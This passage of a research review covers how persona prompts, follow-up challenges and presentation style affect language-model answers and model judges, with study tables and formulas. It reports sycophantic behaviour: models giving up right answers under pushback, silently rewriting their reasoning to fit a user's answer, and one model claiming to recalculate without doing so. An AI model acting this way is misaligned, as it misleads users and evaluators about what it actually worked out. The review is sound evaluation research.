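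*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reported more favourable results for expert roles. Across nine open models and 27 sets of questions, expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of expert. But telling a model an irrelevant detail, either its name or its favourite colour, could lower its accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. This is a worst-case figure, based on the least accurate of 12 names or six colours.

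Newer tests have found little benefit from expert roles on questions with answer keys. *Scientific Agents* (2026) gave a model detailed profiles of scientific professions and tested it on nine benchmarks. Profiles that matched the subject changed average accuracy by −0.6 points (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). Profiles from an unrelated field scored 0.3 points higher than the matching ones. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested five small models on three sets of clinical questions, and role-play prompts lowered the accuracy of all five.

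In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) scored multiple-choice answers against an answer key and a separate set of open-ended answers with a model judge. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. On the open-ended questions, long personas raised the judge's scores in five of eight categories. Scores out of 10 rose by 0.60 in science and technology and 0.40 in reasoning, but fell by 0.65 in coding and 0.10 in mathematics.

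Hu and colleagues suggest that the science persona added no knowledge and scored higher because it produced the structure the judge favoured. This would explain how the judge's scores could rise while accuracy fell, but it isn't certain because the two tests used different questions. Their mathematics example is a plain error in reasoning. When two dice are rolled, only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3, so the chance of at least 3 is 35/36. A small model, Mistral 7B, got this right with no persona. When prompted to answer as a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3.

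*mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest recent model in these tests, profiles of well-known experts and asked it to find problems planted in engineering tasks. It found 94% to 97% of them with or without a profile, so it had little room to improve. On short advice questions with no answer key, four judges compared answers written with a sourced profile against answers written without one. GPT-5.6 preferred the answer written with a profile in 17% of comparisons, Claude Opus 5 in 23%, Grok 4.6 in 50% and DeepSeek V4 in 61%. There were only six questions, but the judges read the same answers, so whether the persona seemed to help depended largely on the choice of judge.

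### Expert decisions and childish voices

A persona can change a model's decisions without making it better at reasoning. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical models roles such as emergency physician or nurse. The models had to decide whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The emergency roles raised accuracy on emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points, but lowered it on routine cases by about 10 points.

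The roles also made the models choose "emergency" more often, by up to 21 percentage points, which alone could explain both results. A model that chooses "emergency" more often will correct some mistakes when most patients need urgent care and make new ones when most don't, even if it assesses symptoms no better than before.

Three language models acting as judges tended to prefer the medical personas' justifications in the emergency cases. Abdullahi and colleagues then had three clinicians among the paper's co-authors compare pairs of justifications on which the judges had agreed unanimously. The clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their verdicts on reasoning quality, so the judges' preference has little expert support even where the judges all agreed.

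A persona can also change a model's voice with little effect on its ability. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) assigned three small reasoning models roles ranging from kindergartener to university teacher, then gave them 1,568 school exam questions. A model judge rated the voices fairly convincing, but accuracy barely changed with the role. The models correctly answered 81% to 90% of the questions above their assigned role's level.

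Explicitly telling the models to answer "idk" to questions beyond their role reduced this to 37% for one model and 43% for another, but it stayed at 80% for the third. A childish answer is therefore poor evidence that a model can't solve a problem, and the same reasoning applies to treating an expert voice as evidence that it can.

### Comparing models under one persona

A test that gives every model the same persona may look fair, but models respond to personas differently. These are some of the results from the eight models that Ji and colleagues tested, with the score for no persona first:

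| Model | Expert depth (1–5) | Followed every checkable instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 74.9% → 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.56 → 3.55 | 76.9% → 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 → 2.04 | 89.0% → 58.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked third of the eight models for depth without a persona and seventh with one, although its score hardly changed. Some of this change in rank may come from the judge, which was itself a Qwen model.

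A program checked whether answers followed the instructions, so the last column doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Gemini 3 Flash led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by more than 14 points without a persona, but by only two points with one. In one failure, a user asked for a search pattern and banned commas. The model gave only the pattern when it had no persona, but as an "analyst" it added an explanation that contained four commas.

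Even a small effect can change a ranking when scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, tested 15 models with three versions of its prompts. The typical change in a model's score between prompts was 14% of the gap between the best and worst models, yet some models moved up to seven places in the overall ranking.

A model's score under one persona prompt reflects both the model and the prompt. That score may be what a hospital needs if it plans to use exactly that prompt, but it doesn't show which model reasons better in general.

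### Crossing personas with blind scoring

To separate the effects, an experimenter can have every model answer every question under every persona, including none. Suppose two models get these average scores for reasoning quality out of 10:

| Model | No persona | Careful philosopher |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 6.6 |

Model B scores higher with no persona, but model A scores higher when both are prompted to answer as a philosopher. The persona raises A's score by 1.0 and B's by 0.1, so A gains 0.9 more from it. Someone who tested the models only with the philosopher prompt would have attributed that 0.9 to model A itself.

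The set of prompts also needs controls, because any change of wording can affect an answer. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and found that answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases. An expert persona from an unrelated field is another useful control. If a marine biologist persona improves answers about restaurant reviews as much as a philosopher persona does, the gain didn't come from the philosopher's expertise.

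The next step is to find out whether A's higher score comes from a better argument. Hiding the prompt from the judge isn't enough, since an answer may begin "As a philosopher". The experimenter can instead have another model rewrite all the answers in the same plain style, keeping every claim, reason and qualification. Judges then score the originals and the rewrites separately, without knowing which model or persona produced them:

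effect of presentation = persona's gain on the originals − persona's gain on the rewrites.

If model A's gain falls from 1.0 on the originals to 0.2 on the rewrites, about 0.8 of the gain came from presentation. If the gain stays at 1.0, the persona probably changed the argument. As in the double-rewrite method described earlier, comparing rewrites only with other rewrites helps cancel out the side effects of rewriting. *Content vs. Form* (2026) included a neutral rewrite of this kind as a baseline when it changed the style of student essays.

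*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, points out that style is often part of substance, so this separation can't be perfect. People should therefore check a sample of rewrites against the originals. Some questions should also have answer keys or planted errors, so the experimenter can see whether a gain on the rewrites comes with more correct answers.

The design needs several judges as well as many questions. When two combinations of model and persona answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores is roughly

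variance = *Q* / number of questions + *J* / number of judges + *R* / (number of questions × number of judges).

*Q* measures how much the difference varies between questions, *J* how much it varies between judges, and *R* the remaining variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that adding questions does not reduce the error that comes from judges. If *J* is 0.04, using one judge leaves a standard error of 0.2 points from this source, even after a million questions. Four judges would halve it to 0.1. The four judges in the test by Ji and colleagues put the gain in depth anywhere from 0.05 to 0.37 points, so an experimenter studying personas may learn more from a few extra judges than from thousands of extra questions.

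## What follow-up questions reveal and what they alter

A judge can question a language model as an oral examiner questions a student, asking it to defend a step, say what would follow if a premise changed, or look for a mistake. But a follow-up question, like a persona prompt, can change the answer the judge is trying to assess.

Suppose a model answers, as in the earlier example, that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 and gives the reason that 3.8 has fewer digits. A judge can then ask it to compare 3.8 with 4.11. If it answers that 4.11 is greater, it isn't applying its stated reason consistently.

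A judge can also change a premise, which works even for questions without an answer key. In the speed-limit example, the judge could ask what the model would conclude if accidents on the neighbouring roads had not fallen. If the comparison matters to the argument, the model should give the new limit more credit. A model that repeats its conclusion with the same confidence probably wasn't relying on the comparison.

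Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of examination in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*. A model interviewer altered existing test questions to make memorised answers less useful, then gave feedback and asked follow-ups. They report that interviews reduce two problems with ordinary model judges, length bias and inconsistency between runs. People may also rely less on appearance after questioning a model, since formatting was less strongly associated with winning in the longer French arena conversations.

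A good defence of a step shows that the model can justify it, but not that the model reached it that way. For example, when asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, but it had actually combined an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

### Nine rounds of the same challenge

Some follow-ups contain no new information. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and then sent the same short message nine times in a row. The table shows accuracy on 2,985 mathematics word problems before any challenge and at its lowest point in the later turns.

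| Repeated message | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy was close to chance to begin with. The questions had five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and telling the model "You are wrong" lowered its accuracy to roughly that level.

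He and colleagues described the changes with two rates. Let *k* be the share of right answers that become wrong at each turn, and *c* the share of wrong answers that become right. If both rates stay constant, accuracy settles where the losses and corrections balance:

long-run accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *k*).

A model that guessed afresh among five options at every turn would have *c* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.8, so its long-run accuracy would be 20%. GPT-4.1 nano's estimated long-run accuracy was 21.8% when the follow-up was "You are wrong". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the same model's accuracy rose by about two percentage points from about 10%. Random switching could explain the rise, according to He and colleagues, because a model that starts below the guessing rate can improve just by guessing.

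In a control run, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 500 of the mathematics questions nine times without being challenged. Its accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the challenges probably caused most of its losses in accuracy. The control did not include GPT-4.1 nano.

Both models were small or old when the study appeared. They also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning when told "Think again". In a smaller test, Claude 3.5 Haiku could reason step by step, and each of five follow-ups also reworded the question. Its accuracy still fell from 80.4% to 50.0% with "You are wrong", compared with a fall from 81.6% to 72.5% with "Think again".

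### One challenge to stronger models

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested four stronger models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each first answer with "Are you sure?" in one copy of the conversation and "You are wrong!" in another.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers lost / wrong ones corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost / wrong ones corrected |
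|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

Gemini 3 Pro changed its correct answers least often, keeping 99% of them after "Are you sure?" and 92% after "You are wrong!". It also corrected the largest share of its mistakes, fixing 7 of 31 after the first prompt and 11 of 31 after the second. Llama 4 Scout made more corrections, but it started with 127 wrong answers.

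The other two models reacted in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 93% of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but only 29% when told it was wrong. GPT-5.2 kept 46% when asked and 77% when told. An evaluator who used only one of these messages would have wrongly concluded that one model was generally firmer than the other.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, also found that wording mattered when they challenged models' verdicts on everyday moral questions. Across ten models, sensitivity to a user who stated the opposite opinion was almost uncorrelated (−0.01) with sensitivity to a user who only disputed the answer.

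Saadat and Nemzer had no control that simply repeated each question, so some of the smaller changes may be random. But random variation can't explain most of the 93 answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost, since it lost only 9 under the other message.

The overall score is less informative than these counts because it treats correcting a wrong answer and abandoning a right one the same. A model gets one point for either change and two for being right both times. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 scored 50 out of 100 and Llama 4 Scout 38, although GPT-5.2 had abandoned more than half of its right answers and Llama only 8%.

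A third follow-up question asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. The rating was added to the model's total if its answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, which Saadat and Nemzer take as a sign that its confidence matched its accuracy. But a model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would get 13,800 by rating its confidence 100 every time. The total therefore gives no evidence that Gemini could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored well above what they would have got by always answering 100, so their ratings contained some information about which of their answers were right.

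### Challenges in conversation and side by side

Models might resist a bad argument when they judge it but accept it when a user makes it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this with eight models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered with step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers paired its answer with a conflicting one from another model. The original answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the conflicting answer was right in the rest.

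The model then saw the other model's full reasoning in one of two ways. In the conversation, the reasoning appeared as a user's reply to the model's original answer. In the judging task, the model saw both answers together and chose the one it judged more accurate. The table shows how often some of the models adopted the challenging answer.

| Model | User's reply | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
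| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| Average of all eight | 56.1% | 43.6% |

Seven of the eight models switched more often in conversation, although the overall differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini could be due to chance. The eighth, GPT-4o mini, switched less often.

The two tasks also differed in that the judging prompt told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before deciding, while the conversational prompt asked for only a letter. Some of the gap may therefore come from the model having no room to reason, rather than from the user's involvement.

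Kim and Khashabi also varied how the user put the challenge. These are averages over the eight models:

| Challenge | Switched from a right answer | Switched from a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 56.1% |
| Formal message with only the answer | 16.4% | 31.7% | 24.1% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 53.8% |
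| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 84.5% |

A short assertion with no reasons persuaded the models far more often than a full argument did. The researchers attribute this to the short message's casual, assertive style. Casualness can't be the whole explanation, because "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" is also casual and was 31 points less persuasive. Also, only the formal messages included an instruction to take the model's earlier analysis into account. A user who says what the answer "should be" may also seem to have the answer key.

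The models did respond to substance. Every kind of challenge worked more often against wrong answers than against right ones. In a sample of 319 pairs, a separate model scored the reasoning on a 25-point scale. When a model switched, the challenger's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher on average than the model's own, and when it held its position, its own reasoning scored 2.58 points higher.

Kim and Khashabi noticed that models seldom apologised when they switched to the user's answer. More often, the models changed or dropped their original reasoning to fit that answer. A judge who read only the last reply could mistake its reasoning for an independent argument.

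### Neutral and leading probes

A probe is a follow-up that tests the reasoning behind an answer. A neutral probe gives no hint about the reply the questioner expects, while a leading one suggests it. Suppose a model has argued that the fall in accidents doesn't show that the new speed limit worked. A judge could ask, "Which premise carries the conclusion?" A good reply would be:

> It's the one about the neighbouring roads, where accidents fell by the same share without a new limit. If they hadn't, I'd give the limit more credit.

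The reply identifies the comparison that matters and explains what would change the conclusion. The judge could instead ask, "The neighbouring roads kept their old limit, so they tell us nothing about the new one, right?" A compliant model might reply:

> That's a good point. Those roads never had the new limit, so we can't use them to judge whether it works. The drop on the main road suggests that it does.

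This reasoning is worse, although it sounds like a thoughtful correction. The neighbouring roads are useful for comparison because their limit stayed the same. The judge supplied the bad reason, and the model adopted it. A leading question can also make a model look better than it is. If the model had first credited the new limit, asking "Shouldn't you compare the neighbouring roads?" would have given it the objection it had missed.

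Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured the effect of supplying the right answer. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, had answered 81 factual questions wrongly and repeated its mistake when asked again. Further re-asking corrected two of the answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. On two other sets of questions, most of the corrected answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B copied the user's answer word for word. These corrections show that a model can accept an answer it is given, but they are little evidence of whether it can find the answer itself.

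Naming an answer also makes an objection more effective. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) compared the objection "I think you are wrong are you sure?" with a version that also named an answer. Across tests on three small models, naming an answer made the models 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more likely to give it.

Smaller choices of wording may matter too. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes research in which models deferred more to users who made statements instead of asking questions, and more to users who wrote in the first person. A question that ends in "right?" falls between a question and a statement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) explains that such endings push people towards agreement in ordinary conversation.

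Even "Which premise carries the conclusion?" implies that the conclusion depends mainly on one premise. For an argument with several independent reasons, "Which premises does the conclusion depend on?" would be fairer. Leading questions are still useful for testing resistance to pressure, provided that the questioner sometimes leads towards the right answer and sometimes away from it. The questioner can then tell whether the model complies with any hint or follows only the good ones.

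### Correction, compliance and chance

A model may change its answer because it has found a mistake, because the user seems to want a change, or because its answers vary whenever anyone asks again. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a control condition that asks for the answer again without challenging it. The challenge and the control should follow the same conversation and leave the same room for reasoning. Suppose two models each start with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones:

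| Follow-up | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to answer again, either model | 10 | 10 |
| Challenge to model A | 40 | 15 |
| Challenge to model B | 12 | 45 |

About ten changes in each column are due to chance. Beyond those, the challenge leads model A to abandon 30 right answers and correct only five wrong ones, so A is mostly complying. Model B corrects 35 wrong answers and abandons two right ones, as we would expect from self-correction. But if the challenge includes the right answer, B may only be copying it.

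Huang and Zhang used a control of this kind. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's challenge and kept everything else the same, including the final request for an answer. The effect of a challenge is then

effect = share of answers changed with the challenge − share changed without it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on the longest arithmetic problems tested, even when it was not challenged. A test without a control would have counted those changes as compliance.

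The arithmetic problems also had known answers, so the researchers could tell which changes were improvements. Polite challenges often led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation. Without a challenge, 15% of its replies contained written working, compared with 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more compliant. When a user stated the opposite view, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

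In one conversation, Haiku correctly said that a result was smaller than 93.5 (the true value was 87). When the user disagreed, Haiku replied, "Let me recalculate more carefully". It showed no calculation, gave the result as 94 and changed its answer to "larger". A judge influenced by reflective wording could easily mistake this reply for a successful correction.

Some of the newest models almost never change their answers when challenged. On the moral questions, GPT-6 Astra changed its first verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replays, and Claude Opus 5 was almost as steady. That is reassuring if the challenges contain no reasons, but a model that never changed its answer could not correct its mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes between giving up a right answer without new information and correcting a wrong one after seeing evidence.

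Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested how much the room for a reply matters. Qwen3 4B answered general-knowledge questions and then received the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With a limit of 96 tokens, it lost 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it lost 13.6% but corrected 43.2%. If *a* is the accuracy before the challenge, then

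change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

A challenge raises accuracy when the starting accuracy, *a*, is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it overturns. This break-even point is the same expression as the long-run accuracy. With the short limit, it was about 59%, and Qwen3 4B started at about 66%, so the challenge slightly lowered its accuracy. With the long limit, the break-even point was 76%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that pushback overturned about 42% of right answers and corrected about 13% of wrong ones. At those rates, pushback would lower the accuracy of any model that was right more than about a quarter of the time.

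Lee concludes that a challenge without new information can work as feedback if the model has room to reason. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the models first answered with single letters, so their long reply to the challenge was their first chance to reason. A neutral request to work through the question might have helped just as much.

All of these experiments scored short answers, so they only partly test whether a model can find a fault in its own argument. Huang and Zhang tested this more directly by replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers with full calculations, some correct and some containing a planted error. When challenged, the model corrected the faulty calculations 57% or 38% of the time, depending on the wording, and abandoned the correct ones only 6% or 4% of the time. But it was less likely to give up a wrong answer that came with a full calculation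 than the same answer given as only a final value.

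## What reduces the effect of style on scores

Most evaluations score a single answer, without follow-up questions. To reduce the effect of style, evaluators can change the judge's instructions or training, the answers, or the task. Arenas instead adjust their ratings after people have voted, but it is unclear whether this helps.

Researchers often measure a remedy by how much more often the judge agrees with human preferences. This can mislead when people share the judge's bias. If both favour bullet points, a judge that loses this preference may agree with people less often. A better test uses pairs of answers with equal substance, or pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style.

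### Changing the instructions

Soumik tested several ways of instructing the five judges whose preference for markdown appeared earlier:

- The rubric had the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning as well as give a verdict.
- Step-by-step judging required a written analysis before the verdict.
- Swapping meant judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagreed.
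- The combined method put the rubric and the step-by-step analysis in one prompt and ran it in both orders.

The table shows how often each judge matched human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of answers with human preference labels.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Rubric | Step by step | Swapping | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
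| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |

The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points, but there is no sign that it reduced the model's bias towards markdown, which went from 0.68 to 0.73. That small rise could be chance. Claude also called fewer ties (50, down from 98), which may explain some of the extra agreement.

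Step-by-step judging alone lowered Claude's markdown bias to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Gemini's agreement with people barely changed, so agreement would have been a poor measure of this method's effect on bias, too.

The combined method also made four of the five judges more favourable to padding. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to 0.28, and Claude's from −0.12 to 0.14. Each score comes from only 50 pairs, so the individual changes are uncertain.

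Soumik's results on LLMBar better show whether attractive style misleads judges. Each LLMBar pair has one clearly better answer and one that is superficially attractive. Step-by-step judging raised Claude's accuracy on 200 of these pairs from 74.0% to 87.0%. It raised three other judges' accuracy by 3 or 4 points and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. Swapping lowered all five judges' accuracy, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. The combined method lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Step-by-step judging is therefore a better default than the combination, even though the combination agreed more with human preferences.

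Soumik's general rubric had little effect on agreement. This fits the earlier finding that model judges favoured structured analyses even without scoring criteria.

### Warnings and worked examples

Wang and colleagues tested three additions to the judge's prompt: a warning against specific biases, five worked examples of resisting each bias, and an instruction for the judge to check its own reasoning for bias. They tested whether these reduced the effects of majority opinion, expert endorsement, answer order and irrelevant sentences. They did not test the additions on markdown or the "wait" phrase, so the results are only indirect evidence about style.

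The table shows average accuracy across five judges when the prompt included a claim that most people or an expert supported a wrong answer. Each preference pair has two answers, and each chemistry question has ten options.

| Claim and questions | No claim | Claim added | With warning | With examples | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, preference pairs | 64% | 47% | 66% | 74% | 57% |
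| Majority, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 54% | 58% |
| Expert, preference pairs | 65% | 64% | 66% | 78% | 65% |
| Expert, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 51% | 55% |

On the preference pairs, the warning restored the accuracy that judges had lost to claims about majority opinion. The worked examples raised accuracy to 10 points above its level with no claim. They added 14 points on the preference pairs with expert claims, though those claims had barely lowered accuracy.

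Removing bias can't explain all of these gains. The majority and the expert are wrong in the published examples, and they were wrong throughout the test. With only two answers to choose from, a judge could therefore have scored well by learning to pick the one the majority or expert did not support.

The remedies also sometimes lowered accuracy. When the chemistry questions included the majority claim, worked examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 43% to 30%, and the warning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 43% to 31%. In all four tests of answer order, worked examples lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

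Ji and colleagues tested a warning about style in SciStyleBench, their benchmark of scientific ideas. On average, it barely helped across four general-purpose judges. The Style Bias Index went from 0.566 to 0.581, and the share of pairs in which the judge gave the higher score to the idea with better substance rose from 50.4% to 55.1%. The effect varied by judge. Without background literature, that share rose from 51% to 76% for Qwen3.5 27B but fell from 86% to 77% for Qwen3.5 4B.

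Telling a judge to be more careful can also make its scores less accurate. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro mark 224 students' mathematics solutions. Instructing it to verify each solution before marking it raised the share of marks at least two points away from the human mark from 28.7% to 34.8%.

### Reasoning judges and reference answers

Some models can either reason before answering or answer directly, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning within one model. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3 4B.

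| Method | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 60.1% | 77.1% | 84.2% |
| Reasoning first | 78.8% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Seven worked examples | 69.4% | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| Reference answer | 70.3% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Rubric for the category | 68.9% | 78.5% | 95.3% |

Reasoning took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as a direct verdict, while seven worked examples took about seven to nine times as much. Rubrics worked best on safety, where they specified what a good refusal should contain.

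Jayarao and colleagues tested length bias by having another model pad the worse answer. Qwen3 4B's verdict stayed the same after padding 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with it. The gain suggests that reasoning reduces the effect of padding, although the measure also counts verdicts that were wrong both times. Their study didn't test markdown, but in JudgeBiasBench attractive formatting still swayed reasoning judges.

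Reasoning is not enough if the judge is too weak. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, scored 46.6% on difficult chat even with reasoning, which is worse than guessing.

The reference answer, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the judge content to compare responses against. Reference answers are harder to use for open questions, because a judge may mark down a good argument that differs from the reference.

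### Training judges to resist style

Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove judges' biases through training. They started with pairs of better and worse answers, then had GPT-4o write more bad answers, each with subtle errors and one deliberately strong stylistic feature, such as an assertive tone. GPT-4o then checked that the original better answer was still better, and they discarded the 11.9% of cases that failed this check.

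Judges that give written verdicts first learned from examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, then received rewards for correct verdicts. Judges that give only a score learned to minimise

loss = −log [*e*^(*s*₊/τ) / (*e*^(*s*₊/τ) + Σ *e*^(*s*ᵢ/τ))],

where *s*₊ is the better answer's score, the sum covers all the worse answers, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. The loss falls as the better answer's score pulls ahead of the others.

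In the table, the first figure is for training without the added style examples, and the second is for training with them. The altered pairs contain cues that favour the worse answer, and JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs with objectively correct verdicts.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, written verdicts | 20.7% → 10.8% | 73.1% → 72.1% | 64.9% → 77.4% | 53.4% → 49.7% |
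| Qwen2.5 7B, scores | 33.3% → 12.2% | 77.0% → 75.5% | 56.9% → 80.5% | 60.9% → 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores | 31.2% → 9.3% | 79.8% → 77.2% | 60.0% → 83.7% | 60.6% → 56.6% |

This is a large improvement on the biases that Zhou and colleagues targeted, but ordinary accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. On three other general benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.8.

The trained judges may have overcorrected. All three became more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals, although a judge that ignored the added cues should do about equally well on both. In the training data, the added answers with strong styling were always worse, so the judges may have learned to penalise the styling itself. The filtering of the test pairs could also have made the altered versions easier. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by putting the attractive style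 on the better answer and checking whether the trained judges mark it down.

Ji and colleagues left the judges unchanged and trained a second model to provide guidance for them. This model, a version of Qwen3.5 4B, reads an idea and describes its style, how far it departs from neutral writing and what the judge should avoid rewarding. With this guidance, the four general-purpose judges gave the idea with better substance a higher score in 75.9% of pairs, up from 50.4% without it. They scored strong ideas written plainly above weak ideas written persuasively in 89.9% of pairs, up from 55.4%.

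The Style Bias Index improved much less, from 0.566 to 0.501, and the whole improvement came from Llama 3.1 8B. Without Llama, the average worsened from about 0.43 to 0.46. The advice therefore mainly helped judges recognise substance. Some of that help may be specific to the benchmark, because the adviser can tell the judge whether an unusual feature is a matter of style or substance. If the adviser has learned to recognise the benchmark's hollow and flawed ideas, it is making part of the judgement itself. Ji and colleagues did not test the judges' ordinary accuracy outside SciStyleBench.

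### Rewriting answers into one style

Soumik recommends putting answers into the same format before judging them, but did not test this. *SGHA* (2026) used a light version of this to compare systems that propose research problems. It put each system's output into a template with fields such as "problem statement" and "evaluation plan", hid the system's name and left missing fields blank. A template like this makes layout consistent but leaves differences in tone, and blank fields may still count against a proposal.

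Rewriting the whole answer can remove more of the style, but it helps only if style caused the wrong score. *RealMath-Eval* took 72 student solutions that Gemini 3 Pro had marked at least two points too high or too low, and rewrote them in a standard format. After rewriting, 64 of the marks were still at least two points off, so untidy presentation was evidently not the main problem. Some of the other eight marks might have improved even if the original solutions had been marked again, since the test used only badly marked solutions.

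A rewrite can also change the argument. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) restyled sentences from peer reviews to hide whether a person or a model had written them, and one of its rules was "NO modal hedges". In the speed-limit answer, that rule could turn "could have made the main road safer too" into "made the main road safer too", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model reversing a reason in a student's essay when it was supposed to be correcting the grammar. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which the reason now counts against. A judge who marked the essay down for this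 would be penalising the student for the model's mistake. The model had seen an expert's feedback on the essay, which may have encouraged it to change more than the grammar.

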